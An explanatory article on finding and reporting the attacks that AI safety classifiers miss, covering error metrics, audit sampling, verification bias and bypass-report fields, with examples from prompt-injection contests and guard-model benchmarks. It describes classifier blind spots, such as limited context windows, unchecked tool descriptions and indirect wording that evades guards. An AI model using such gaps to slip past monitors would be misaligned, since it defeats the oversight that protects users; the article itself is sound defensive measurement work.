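# Reporting the attacks a safety classifier misses: records, diagnosis, retraining and benchmarks

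## What a safety classifier does and what counts as a miss

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm or for attack. Companies run these classifiers alongside large language models to screen what users type and what the model writes back. Vendors also sell them as guard models, guardrails or detectors. A classifier can wrongly flag harmless text (a false positive) or pass harmful text (a false negative, or miss). People notice false positives because ordinary messages get blocked and their senders complain. A miss triggers no alert, and whoever got the text through has little reason to report it. Operators therefore learn about misses only if they look for them or an outsider tells them.

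### From text to score to decision

The classifier takes in a text and computes a confidence score. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful, but a score of 0.50 means a 50% chance only if the classifier is calibrated. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores at or above it and passes the rest.

Classifiers produce the score in different ways. A small detector usually outputs a probability directly. A general-purpose language model can also be used as a classifier. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) asked two such models whether a text was an attempt to steer an assistant away from its user's request, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. Some guard models output only the word "safe" or "unsafe", so the operator has no score to set a threshold on.

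A threshold that works on short messages can wrongly flag many long documents, because software often cuts a long document into windows and flags the whole document if any window reaches the threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the arithmetic: if a harmless window sets off the detector with probability p, a harmless document of N windows does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01 and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, the probability is 98%. The real figure is probably lower, because the formula treats the windows as independent and neighbouring windows rarely are.

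A classifier can also flag an attack without blocking it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which detects attacks on language models, returns two values for each request, "detected" and "filtered". If an operator sets it to annotate rather than block, the log will show attacks that it detected but that still reached the model. These don't count as misses because the classifier detected them, and any fault lies in the setting.

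Operators can put a classifier at several places, and Microsoft supports four: the user's prompt, a tool call that an agent proposes, the content that the tool returns, and the final output. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. Tool outputs and retrieved documents need screening because an outsider may have written them and hidden instructions for the model inside, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two classifiers in the company's coding agent. One scans tool outputs for hidden instructions and adds a warning, and the other judges risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most of the company's paid individual and team plans now start in auto mode.

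A miss happens at one place in such a system, so *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, scores each component of an exchange separately. For example, a guard may correctly pass a harmless question and then miss the harmful answer to it.

### Four outcomes in a worked example

Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads staff email and can send replies. A detector scores every incoming email for hidden instructions. Its threshold is 0.50, the default for all fifteen detectors that Liu tested. The company tries the detector on 200 attacks and 1,800 harmless emails, with these (invented) results:

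| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks | 170 true positives | 30 false negatives (misses) |
| 1,800 harmless emails | 36 false positives | 1,764 true negatives |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the number of misses divided by all harmful inputs, here 30/200, or 15%. Recall is one minus the FNR, here 85%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the number of harmless inputs flagged divided by all harmless inputs, here 36/1,800, or 2%.

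Accuracy, the share of all emails that the detector gets right, is (170 + 1,764)/2,000 = 96.7%, even though the detector misses about one attack in seven. A detector that flagged nothing would reach 90% on the same test, because nine emails in ten are harmless. Accuracy is less informative when the event being detected is rarer. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, worked with contest data in which 0.814% of first-phase attempts on an email assistant fully succeeded, so predicting "no success" every time would be more than 99% accurate.

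Precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, also depends on the mix. In the test it is 170/206, or 82.5%. If one in a thousand live emails is an attack, then out of 100,000 emails the detector flags 85 of the 100 attacks and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless messages, and precision drops to about 4%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated a similar drop for two real detectors, from 0.893 to 0.070 and from 0.813 to 0.038, as the ratio of harmless messages to attacks went from 90:10 to 999:1. The FNR and FPR do not depend on the mix in this way, which is the reason to report them. Live traffic is unlabeled, however, so the operator has to estimate the misses.

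Both rates have to be reported, because a classifier that flags everything has an FNR of zero. Anthropic publishes both for its two-stage action classifier. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones that the agent had attempted in real sessions. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. Adding it lowered the FPR to 0.4% and raised the FNR to 17%.

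AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes the threshold out of the comparison. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is coin-tossing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The email test contains 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 such pairs. The table does not settle the AUROC, but it does bound it:

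- The 170 flagged attacks certainly outscore the 1,764 harmless emails that passed. That is 299,880 pairs, or 83.3%.
- The 30 misses certainly score below the 36 false positives. That is 1,080 pairs lost, or 0.3%.

So the AUROC lies somewhere between 0.833 and 0.997, and only the individual scores can narrow it further.

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set several guards to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, then tested them on indirectly worded harmful requests. WildGuard, an open guard model, had an AUROC of 0.96 on these requests but flagged 54% of them. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would tolerate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore reports both AUROC and the share of attacks caught at false positive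 rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

### Passing the text, obeying it, doing harm

A miss occurs when the classifier passes an attack, whether or not the model behind it complies or harm follows. People often confuse these three events. The email detector's 30 misses still count as misses even if the assistant ignored every one of those emails.

The contest behind the email data shows that a submission can evade detection without making the assistant do what the attacker wants. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant and recorded each stage separately. Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, 180,000 went undetected. The assistant called its email tool in 7,200 of those cases (4%), and in about 3,000 it sent the content that the attacker wanted. Among the 183,000 submissions that the defences did detect, it called the tool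 in 34,000 (about 19%). Abdelnabi and colleagues take this difference as a sign of a trade-off between evading detection and steering the model. Some of the difference may arise because contestants also submitted things that were hardly attacks. The dataset has a separate label for whether a submission was a valid attempt, so the 180,000 is not a count of misses.

Karne found the opposite pattern with harmful requests typed by a user, where the guards often missed the requests that the model answered. He rewrote 647 requests at three levels of explicitness, keeping the intent fixed. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect, and the guards also did worst on the indirect wording. Of 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form and answered in a softer one, the four text guards each passed between 153 and 321. A plausible explanation for the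 difference is that an injected email has to push the assistant into an action, which makes it conspicuous, while a softly worded question does not. Neither result supports a general rule about how dangerous a miss is, so the model's response needs its own entry next to the classifier's verdict.

Actual harm is a further step. In Karne's experiment, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, but they were judging only the text. Nobody acted on those answers, just as nobody lost money through the simulated mailbox.

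### Harmful under which policy

A text counts as a miss only if it was harmful, and a written policy has to define what is harmful. Without one, two reviewers will count different misses in the same log. The email company might define an attack as an email that tries to make the assistant do something its user did not ask for. A colleague's request for a contract by Friday is an instruction, but it is harmless under this policy because it addresses the human reader. A newsletter that asks AI assistants to summarise it favourably is an attack. Under a narrower policy that covers only sending, forwarding and deleting mail, the newsletter is harmless and the detector is right to pass it.

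The prompt for Anthropic's action classifier has slots in which users state what they trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. The classifier's 17% false-negative rate comes from only 52 real actions, of which it missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but misjudged consent, because the user had said something that looked like permission but did not cover what the agent was about to do. Whether such a case counts as a miss depends on the rule for interpreting permission.

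### Fourteen classifiers on one test

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open classifiers on 79,331 English samples, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. The table shows seven of the 14, with false positive rates (FPRs) calculated from the paper's recall and precision figures.

| Classifier | Parameters | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 16.0% | 46% |
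| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 22.8% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 26.2% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 54.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 12 billion | 66.7% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 75.1% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 84.2% | 10% |

Qwen Guard has the best recall, at 83.97%. The paper's headline claim that larger models miss "up to 75%" refers to GPT-OSS Safeguard. MetaHateBERT has even lower recall, but its makers built it only for hate speech. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. They may be right, but Qwen Guard also flags nearly half of the safe samples, and ranking by recall doesn't penalize it for that.

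These results may reflect the test as well as the classifiers. About 85% of the samples, and all of the safe ones, come from a single dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. Its labels come from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. A sample counts as unsafe if its highest score exceeds 0.5. More than half of the "safe" samples score between 0.4 and 0.5, so the false-alarm figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The score also averages a prompt with its continuation. If the classifiers were given only the prompts, as the paper's limitations suggest, some labels depend on text that no classifier was given.

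Moving the cut from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Qwen Guard's recall from 71% to 92%. The classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, but about 20,700 of them count as misses under the first labelling and about 1,500 under the second. Qwen Guard also has a middle verdict, "controversial", which the comparison counts as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers recall to 46.75% and moves the model from first place to tenth. Qwen Guard still has the highest recall at every cut that Harsh and colleagues tried, so its lead depends less on the cut than the percentages do.

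The choice of datasets matters as much. Llama Guard catches 92% of the samples from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help, but only 22% of the unsafe ones from RealToxicityPrompts. It lets through 88% of the profanity, which is a failure only if the operator's policy forbids swearing. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which applies whatever policy the operator writes into its prompt, has an FPR of only 7% in this comparison. *Exstill* (2026) compared two new guards of its own with four public ones on 21 other benchmarks, where the same 20-billion-parameter model flagged at least 17.8% of harmless content. Liu tested PIGuard, a detector of injected instructions, on two public benchmarks with its FPR held at 1% on both, and it caught 95.1% of the attacks on one and 2.1% on the other.

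## Finding misses and estimating how many remain

The email company can count its detector's misses on a labelled test, but not in live email, because reviewers usually check the emails the detector flagged and rarely open the ones it passed.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors send patients with an abnormal scan for a biopsy and send most of the others home, so they learn the true condition mainly of patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The scan detected 50 of the 55 cancers confirmed by biopsy, so its sensitivity (the medical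 word for recall) appears to be 91%.

Scaling up the number of cancers found in each group to the group's full size corrects the figure. If the biopsied patients are typical of their group, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the normal ones (400 × 5/40). Sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%, and the FNR is 43% instead of 9%.

This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who got a biopsy. But a doctor who orders a biopsy after a normal scan probably has a reason, such as symptoms. The 40 biopsied patients would then be sicker than the other 360, and the correction would overestimate the number of misses. The same bias occurs when a security team opens a passed email because it looked odd.

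The bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. A related problem arises when researchers check positives and negatives by different standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a lung-scan study in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the reference test, and researchers applied a different standard to the other 74. An operator does something similar if security staff check the flagged emails and a language model checks the passed ones. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, using different standards can bias the result in either direction.

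Lawyers have a routine check for missed documents, called an elusion test. In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents, which it often finds by searching a large collection for agreed terms. The documents that the search did not return, plus any that reviewers rejected, form the "null set". To run the test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set. The elusion rate is the share of documents in the sample that are relevant.

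A low elusion rate can be misleading. In 2023, in the Illinois patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from its null set and found 2 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set had grown to 662,502 documents, and the special master, a lawyer whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, calculated from that rate that about 530 relevant documents had been missed. One more targeted search then returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

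This result is only weak evidence against the sampling, although the special master thought it cast doubt on the elusion test. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time, and 28 is well within the estimate of 530. His other point is stronger. The null set probably included hundreds of thousands of emails outside the scope of the case, which lower the elusion rate without changing how many relevant documents the search missed.

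The elusion rate also doesn't show how many documents the search found. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents in that round. If those were all it had found, 530 misses would mean a recall of about 9%. If the count includes the more than two thousand documents it had produced late in the case, recall would be around 80%. The elusion rate is 0.08% in both cases. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that federal courts have given litigants no general measure of a successful search.

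### Where known misses come from

Operators learn of misses in six main ways, and each one favours certain kinds.

| Source | Misses it tends to turn up | Misses it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Red team (testers who attack the classifier on purpose) | New techniques, ideally before real attackers use them | Wording the testers would not think of |
| Bounty (payment to outsiders for bypasses) | Techniques from a wider range of people | Anything an attacker would rather keep |
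| User reports | Attacks that the recipient noticed and disliked | Hidden text, and harmful content the user wanted |
| Slower second classifier | Misses anywhere in the log | Inputs that fool both classifiers |
| Incident investigation | Misses that led to visible damage, and similar ones in the log | Attacks that failed or did unnoticed damage |
| Random audit of passed inputs | Any kind, in proportion to how common it is | Rare kinds, and attacks that reviewers do not recognise |

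Red teams can show that a kind of miss exists, but they choose their own inputs, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often a classifier misses in live traffic. They also can't think of everything. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash has a separate classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so a miss is a conversation with such signs that the classifier passed. In one conversation that a tester would be unlikely to write, a user wrote only in a private code of shapes and colours that they had made up earlier for these thoughts. The classifier did not react, though the chatbot understood and offered crisis resources.

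Bounties bring in more people, but the number of reports they produce is not a rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards), records 113 reports from outside participants. The researchers estimated the hours of work behind these reports from how often people were active, and calibrated the estimate with a survey in which participants may have overstated their hours. Even exact hours would only give reports per hour, which measures how hard the system is to break, whereas an FNR needs the number of harmful inputs as its denominator.

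User reports have the same problem. The number of reports depends on how many attacks arrive, what share the detector passes, what share of those the recipients notice, and what share of those they report. If the email company gets 40 reports this month after 20 last month, the detector may have become worse, attackers may have been busier, or the company may have added a "report" button. Reports are especially unreliable for instructions that an attacker hid in an email for the assistant to read, because recipients may never see them.

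*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared user reports at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, with a direct estimate of the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Across policies, this share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. People under-report many harms, they don't report content they were looking for, and rare violations produce too few reports to track.

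A second classifier can search the whole log, provided that it rereads what the first one passed. The second stage of Anthropic's action classifier cannot find misses, because it rechecks only what the first stage flagged. Ash's auditors did it the other way round. They had a language model judge every conversation four times, and psychologists then read the ones that the judge had flagged and the classifier had passed:

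| Batch of 10,000 conversations | Judge's votes needed | Sent to psychologists | Confirmed misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 of 4 | 276 | 45 |
| December 2025 | 3 of 4 | 68 | 35 |

In December, Stamatis and colleagues raised the number of votes a conversation needed for review, because the psychologists could not keep up. The share of reviewed conversations that were real misses rose from 16% to 51%, but nobody read December's conversations with one or two votes. In 77 of the 80 confirmed misses, the chatbot gave crisis resources without the classifier's help. The counts still don't give the classifier's FNR, because the psychologists checked possible misses but not the 456 conversations that the classifier and the judge both flagged. This is the reverse of the usual verification bias, in which only flagged cases get careful review.

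Comparing two classifiers on groups of similar conversations can reveal whole categories of misses. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that sorts conversations into clusters by topic. A language model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of it that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison assumes the concern score is correct, so a miss that the scoring model also rated as low concern would not show up. Clio also finds patterns only across many conversations, so it is no use for finding a single extreme case.

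The second search can use the same classifier instead of a separate model. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained a probe, a small model that reads a classifier's internal states, to estimate whether the classifier's verdict was right. Across twelve comparisons, the probe caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of the missed unsafe items than a similar probe given only the confidence score. So a classifier's internal states can contain information about an attack that its final score does not reflect, and an operator who searches only by score will overlook some misses that could be found.

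Incident investigations start from damage and work backwards, so they tend to overlook attacks that caused none. In the LLMail-Inject contest, only about 4% of the undetected submissions made the assistant call its email tool, and an investigator who started from suspicious outgoing mail would never find the rest. But one confirmed miss gives the investigator something to search for. The search that found 28 documents in the Deal Genius case was targeted in this way. It found far more per document read than random sampling did, but its yield can't be extrapolated to the whole null set.

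### A stratified audit, step by step

Estimating how many misses remain requires a random sample of passed inputs. Because misses are rare, auditors often divide the passed inputs into groups (strata) by score and sample the riskier groups more heavily.

Suppose that the email company's detector passes 1,000,000 emails in three months. Of these, 990,000 score low and 10,000 score just under the threshold. Reviewers read a random sample from each group, with these (invented) results:

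| | Passed emails | Emails read | Attacks found | Emails each one stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 | 495 |
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 31 | | 795 |

The reviewers have also confirmed 1,200 real attacks among the flagged emails. Adding the estimated 795 that the detector missed gives a total of 1,995 attacks and an FNR of about 40%. The elusion rate is 795 in a million, or 0.08%, the same as in the Deal Genius case.

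If the company pooled the two samples without weighting them, it would find 31 attacks in 3,000 emails and conclude that the detector had missed over 10,000. That estimate would be too high because near-threshold emails make up a third of the pooled sample but only 1% of the passed mail.

The estimate of 795 is very uncertain. The textbook method treats the error as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and gives a 95% interval from about −180 to 1,770 misses. The number of misses can't be negative, so the method has failed here. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studied the same problem in document searches and found that normal intervals often contain the true recall less frequently than their stated confidence level implies, especially when relevant documents are rare among the unretrieved ones.

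He recommends calculating, for each group, how plausible every possible number of relevant documents is given the sample. (This is called a beta-binomial posterior, here with both prior parameters set to 0.5.) A computer then draws many random values from each group's distribution, calculates the recall each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For the two email groups, treating the 1,200 catches as known, this gives roughly 340 to 2,600 misses and an FNR between 22% and 69%. The 15% the company measured on its own test is below this range, so live attacks are probably harder for the detector than the ones in the test.

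Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the single attack among the low scorers. Suppose the reviewers had happened to draw one attack fewer or one more:

| Attacks found among 2,000 low scorers | Estimated misses in total | Estimated FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 20% |
| 1 | 795 | 40% |
| 2 | 1,290 | 52% |

By contrast, finding 29 or 31 attacks near the threshold instead of 30 would change the estimated total by only 10. The low-score group accounts for about 99% of the estimate's variance. Even if there were 495 attacks among the low scorers, a sample of 2,000 would contain none of them 37% of the time.

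Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in their example, where finding one false negative instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the reference test. The true AUROC was 0.750, but five runs on the same data gave corrected values between 0.550 and 0.852. The correction was right on average, but a single study could have made the test look nearly worthless or very good.

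The direct remedy is to read more low-scoring emails, but at one attack in 2,000, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 to find 30. With the same 3,000 emails, the company could get the most precise estimate of the total by reading about 2,785 low scorers and 215 near the threshold, which would cut the standard error from about 500 misses to 435. The extra near-threshold emails in the current split hardly improve the estimate, but they supply 30 real misses to study, and a company may reasonably prefer that.

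Dobi and colleagues extend this idea by giving each item its own chance of selection, in proportion to its views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of being drawn. They divide by these chances when estimating, so the risk score affects the estimate's precision but does not bias it. At Pinterest, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations into a sample of the same size. Giving the score too much weight makes the estimate less precise, however. In a simulation, weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself. This is because an item with a very low score is then very unlikely to be drawn, and if it turns out to be a violation, it counts for a very large number of others.

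When attacks are rare, reviewers' false alarms distort the measured share of violations more than the attacks they overlook. If the true share is θ, and reviewers catch a share r of violations and wrongly mark a share f of harmless items, the measured share is rθ + f(1 − θ). Dobi and colleagues note that with θ and f both at 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are mistakes. In the email audit, a reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless email in 2,000 would be expected to add one false attack among the low scorers. That single error could account for the entire estimate of 495 misses, so the company should have several experts check that one email before it reports an FNR of 40%. Pinterest has a similar rule for suspicious jumps in its daily figures and sends the items that most affect the estimate to specialists first.

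Rechecking the positives catches only false alarms. If the reviewers overlook half of the attacks they read, the estimate of the misses will be half of what it should be. An operator can measure how many attacks reviewers overlook by having experts reread a random part of the sample, including the emails that reviewers called harmless. Pinterest sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers for this purpose.

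### When the audit finds nothing

An audit can find no misses even when some remain. If a share p of the passed inputs are attacks, a random sample of n inputs contains none with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so when a sample contains no attacks, the upper 95% bound on p is about 3/n (the rule of three). Had the reviewers found no attacks among the 2,000 low-scoring emails, the estimate for that group would have been zero misses, but the upper bound would have been 3/2,000 of 990,000, or 1,485. To lower the bound to 100 misses, they would have to read 29,700 emails and find no attacks.

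Published results sometimes skip this step. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correcting for verification bias. The study had no known false negatives, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. Webber sees a perverse incentive for people who grade their own searches. A smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed document, so if they report only the point estimate, the least thorough check is the most likely to show perfect recall. Reporting an interval removes that advantage because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

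The bound can also mislead if its denominator is all conversations rather than those involving risk. Besides searching with the language-model judge, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing any verdicts. The clinicians found no case in which a person at risk got no crisis resources, so by the rule of three, such failures occur in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 6 of the 600 conversations involved any risk. Handling all 6 correctly is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, so up to 46% of at-risk people could be getting no crisis resources. The two figures are consistent, because if 1% of conversations involve risk, failures in 0.5% of all conversations would be half of the risky ones. Both figures describe the whole system, including the chatbot, and don't measure the classifier's own FNR.

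### Estimating from the overlap of two searches

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total from two incomplete searches. Suppose that a second classifier and a team of investigators separately search the same month of passed emails. The classifier finds 60 misses and the investigators find 50, with 20 in common. The investigators found 20 of the classifier's 60, or one third. If they found one third of all the misses, their 50 imply a total of 150:

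60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two searches found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different misses, so about 60 of the estimated 150 remain to be found. Allowing only for sampling error, the total could be roughly 110 to 190.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the investigators are no more likely to find a miss because the classifier found it too. Real searches usually break this assumption because some attacks are easier to spot for everyone. Suppose there are really 300 misses, 100 of them easy to find and 200 hard:

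| | Easy (100) | Hard (200) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | finds 50% = 50 | finds 5% = 10 | 60 |
| Investigators | find 40% = 40 | find 5% = 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 |

These counts are almost the same as before, and the formula gives 146, less than half the true number. In the extreme case, neither search can recognise attacks in a certain language. Those attacks then add nothing to any of the three counts, and the estimate stays at 150 whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. The counts alone are not enough to detect this error, because a large overlap could mean either that the searches were thorough or that they were alike.

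The estimate can also be too high. If the classifier searches mostly short emails and the investigators mostly long ones, they will find few of the same attacks. With an overlap of 5 instead of 20, the formula would give 600. Failing to recognise that two reports describe the same email also raises the estimate. The method doesn't work for red-team results, because testers write new attacks instead of searching a fixed set of emails, so there is no total to estimate.

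Using a random audit as one of the two searches can avoid the shared blind spot. A random sample includes easy and hard misses in proportion to their numbers, so the share of its misses that the other search also found is a fair estimate of that search's recall. Reviewers must still recognise the hard misses when they read them, and the sample must be large enough to contain a useful number of misses. Ash's auditors used their 600 random conversations in this way to check the language-model judge. It had flagged all 6 of the risky ones, so its recall could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. They divided the three failures it had helped to find by this range and estimated that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. This assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a risky conversation that the chatbot mishandled as one that it handled well. They couldn't test this with the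 sample, because the chatbot had handled all 6 risky conversations well.

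## What a bypass report records and how a miss is replayed

In the email company's audit, one attack among 2,000 low-scoring emails raised the estimated number of misses from 300 to 795. Before the company relies on that figure, someone other than the original reviewer should be able to run the same email through the same detector and get the same result. A bypass report makes this possible by recording the input, the state of the system when the input arrived, the classifier's score and decision, and the reason for calling the text harmful.

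### What existing forms collect

Most forms for reporting problems with AI systems collect too little information to replay a miss. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms and draft formats from AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. OpenAI's security form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. The number of required fields ranges from 4 on the Bugcrowd form to as many as 20 on the form from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

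A reporting form with more fields does not always collect more information. Longpre and colleagues looked for 29 kinds of information, such as severity and steps to reproduce. The AI Incident Database covers 9 of them with 19 fields, while the Bugcrowd form covers 11 with 7 fields, presumably because the 11 include details that the platform can infer.

Most of the forms have no field for system details beyond the model's name, if that, and leave the rest to free text. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the access channel and the reporter's location, which determines the local law that applies. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API (an interface for other software) or another company's product. A report that names only "Claude" doesn't identify which classifiers screened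 the text.

None of the 29 kinds of information is a classifier's score or threshold. The omission is understandable because the forms cover every sort of AI flaw, but a team collecting misses has to add these fields itself.

FLARE-AI presents a reporting form of the same name, which Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so it has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The required fields are a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. The paper elsewhere calls contact details optional, so it is unclear what the identifier must contain. The fields that matter most for a replay are optional: session identifiers for finding the logs, steps to reproduce, statistics on how reliably the flaw occurs, and evidence files. A valid report may therefore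 be impossible to replay if its description doesn't include the full input.

The paper's sample report, on extracting part of a model's weights, has a similar gap. Its system field reads "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", so a developer has to work out from the free-text entries that the finding requires the API. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether FLARE-AI reports are easier to act on than others.

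### What each field is for

For a missed attack, a full record needs the following fields.

| Field | What nobody can reproduce or check without it |
|---|---|
| Exact input, with its encoding | The score, because a retyped copy may differ in characters that readers cannot see |
| Conversation history | Any verdict that depended on earlier messages |
| Span the classifier saw | Whether it misjudged the attack or never received it |
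| Classifier version | The original score, once the provider has updated the model |
| Host model version | The model's response, and any tool call that the classifier judged |
| Policy version | The rule that made the text harmful |
| System prompt and settings | The verdict of a classifier that follows written instructions |
| Raw score, its direction and the threshold | How close the classifier came to flagging the text |
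| Decision and run status | Whether the classifier ran at all |
| Expected label with a reason | The claim that this was a miss |
| Attack pattern and harm category | Nothing in the replay, but the search for similar misses needs them |
| Number of tries and successes | How often the input gets through |
| Time and session identifier | The link to the logs, and with it most of the other fields |

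### The input and the part that the classifier saw

The reporter should attach the original email file, because a screenshot is not enough for a replay. A classifier processes character codes, and the source of an email can contain text that the mail program doesn't display, invisible characters, and letters that look identical but have different codes. The operator should store the file unchanged along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

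For a chatbot or an agent, the input also includes the conversation. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail that checks whether an agent's tool calls, and the data they return, fit what the user asked for. By default, it uses at most 10 turns of the conversation. If the user permitted a payment in turn 1 and the agent makes it in turn 14, the guardrail's input doesn't include the permission. It also wouldn't include an attack that started in turn 1.

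The guardrail's output includes the messages it evaluated. An older version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* had a single field for them, "checked_text". The newer sample output has two fields that should hold the same slice of the conversation but contain different messages. This is probably a mistake in the documentation, but nobody could tell from a real log like that which message the guardrail had evaluated. A report should include the full conversation and the slice, because the difference between them may explain the miss.

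Long inputs cause a similar problem. Meta's *Prompt Guard* has a window of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning each segment. If the operator splits a document, the report should include the segment boundaries, because an instruction that runs across two segments may look harmless in each. Other services accept the whole text but check it less accurately. A mid-2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for injection detection. Beyond that limit, accuracy drops but the service returns no error. The limit may have changed since, which is another reason to record the date.

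Some services report how much text they checked. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines two counts, the characters that the guardrail checked and the total. If the counts are 2,000 and 5,000, the operator knows that 60% of the text went unchecked, but not which part. The bypass report therefore still needs to record where the attack and the checked text were.

A classifier may also check less text than people assume. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, its moderation service covers the arguments a model passes to a tool and the tool's output, but not the tool's name, description or schema (the definition of its inputs). Harmful text in a tool description would therefore pass even if the classifier would catch the same words in a message.

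### Versions, prompts and settings

Model names often don't identify a version. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists "omni-moderation-latest", which can later point to a newer model, and the dated version "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI moderation guardrail* uses the "latest" name by default and explains how to pin a dated version for reproducibility. An operator who logs only the "latest" name may not be able to tell which model produced an old score.

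The Mozilla.ai software also applies its own rule, rejecting a text if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. A report on a text that got through this system therefore needs OpenAI's verdict, Mozilla.ai's verdict and the versions of both programs. Amazon's service makes it easier to record the version, because the response format in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* includes the version of the guardrail that the operator configured.

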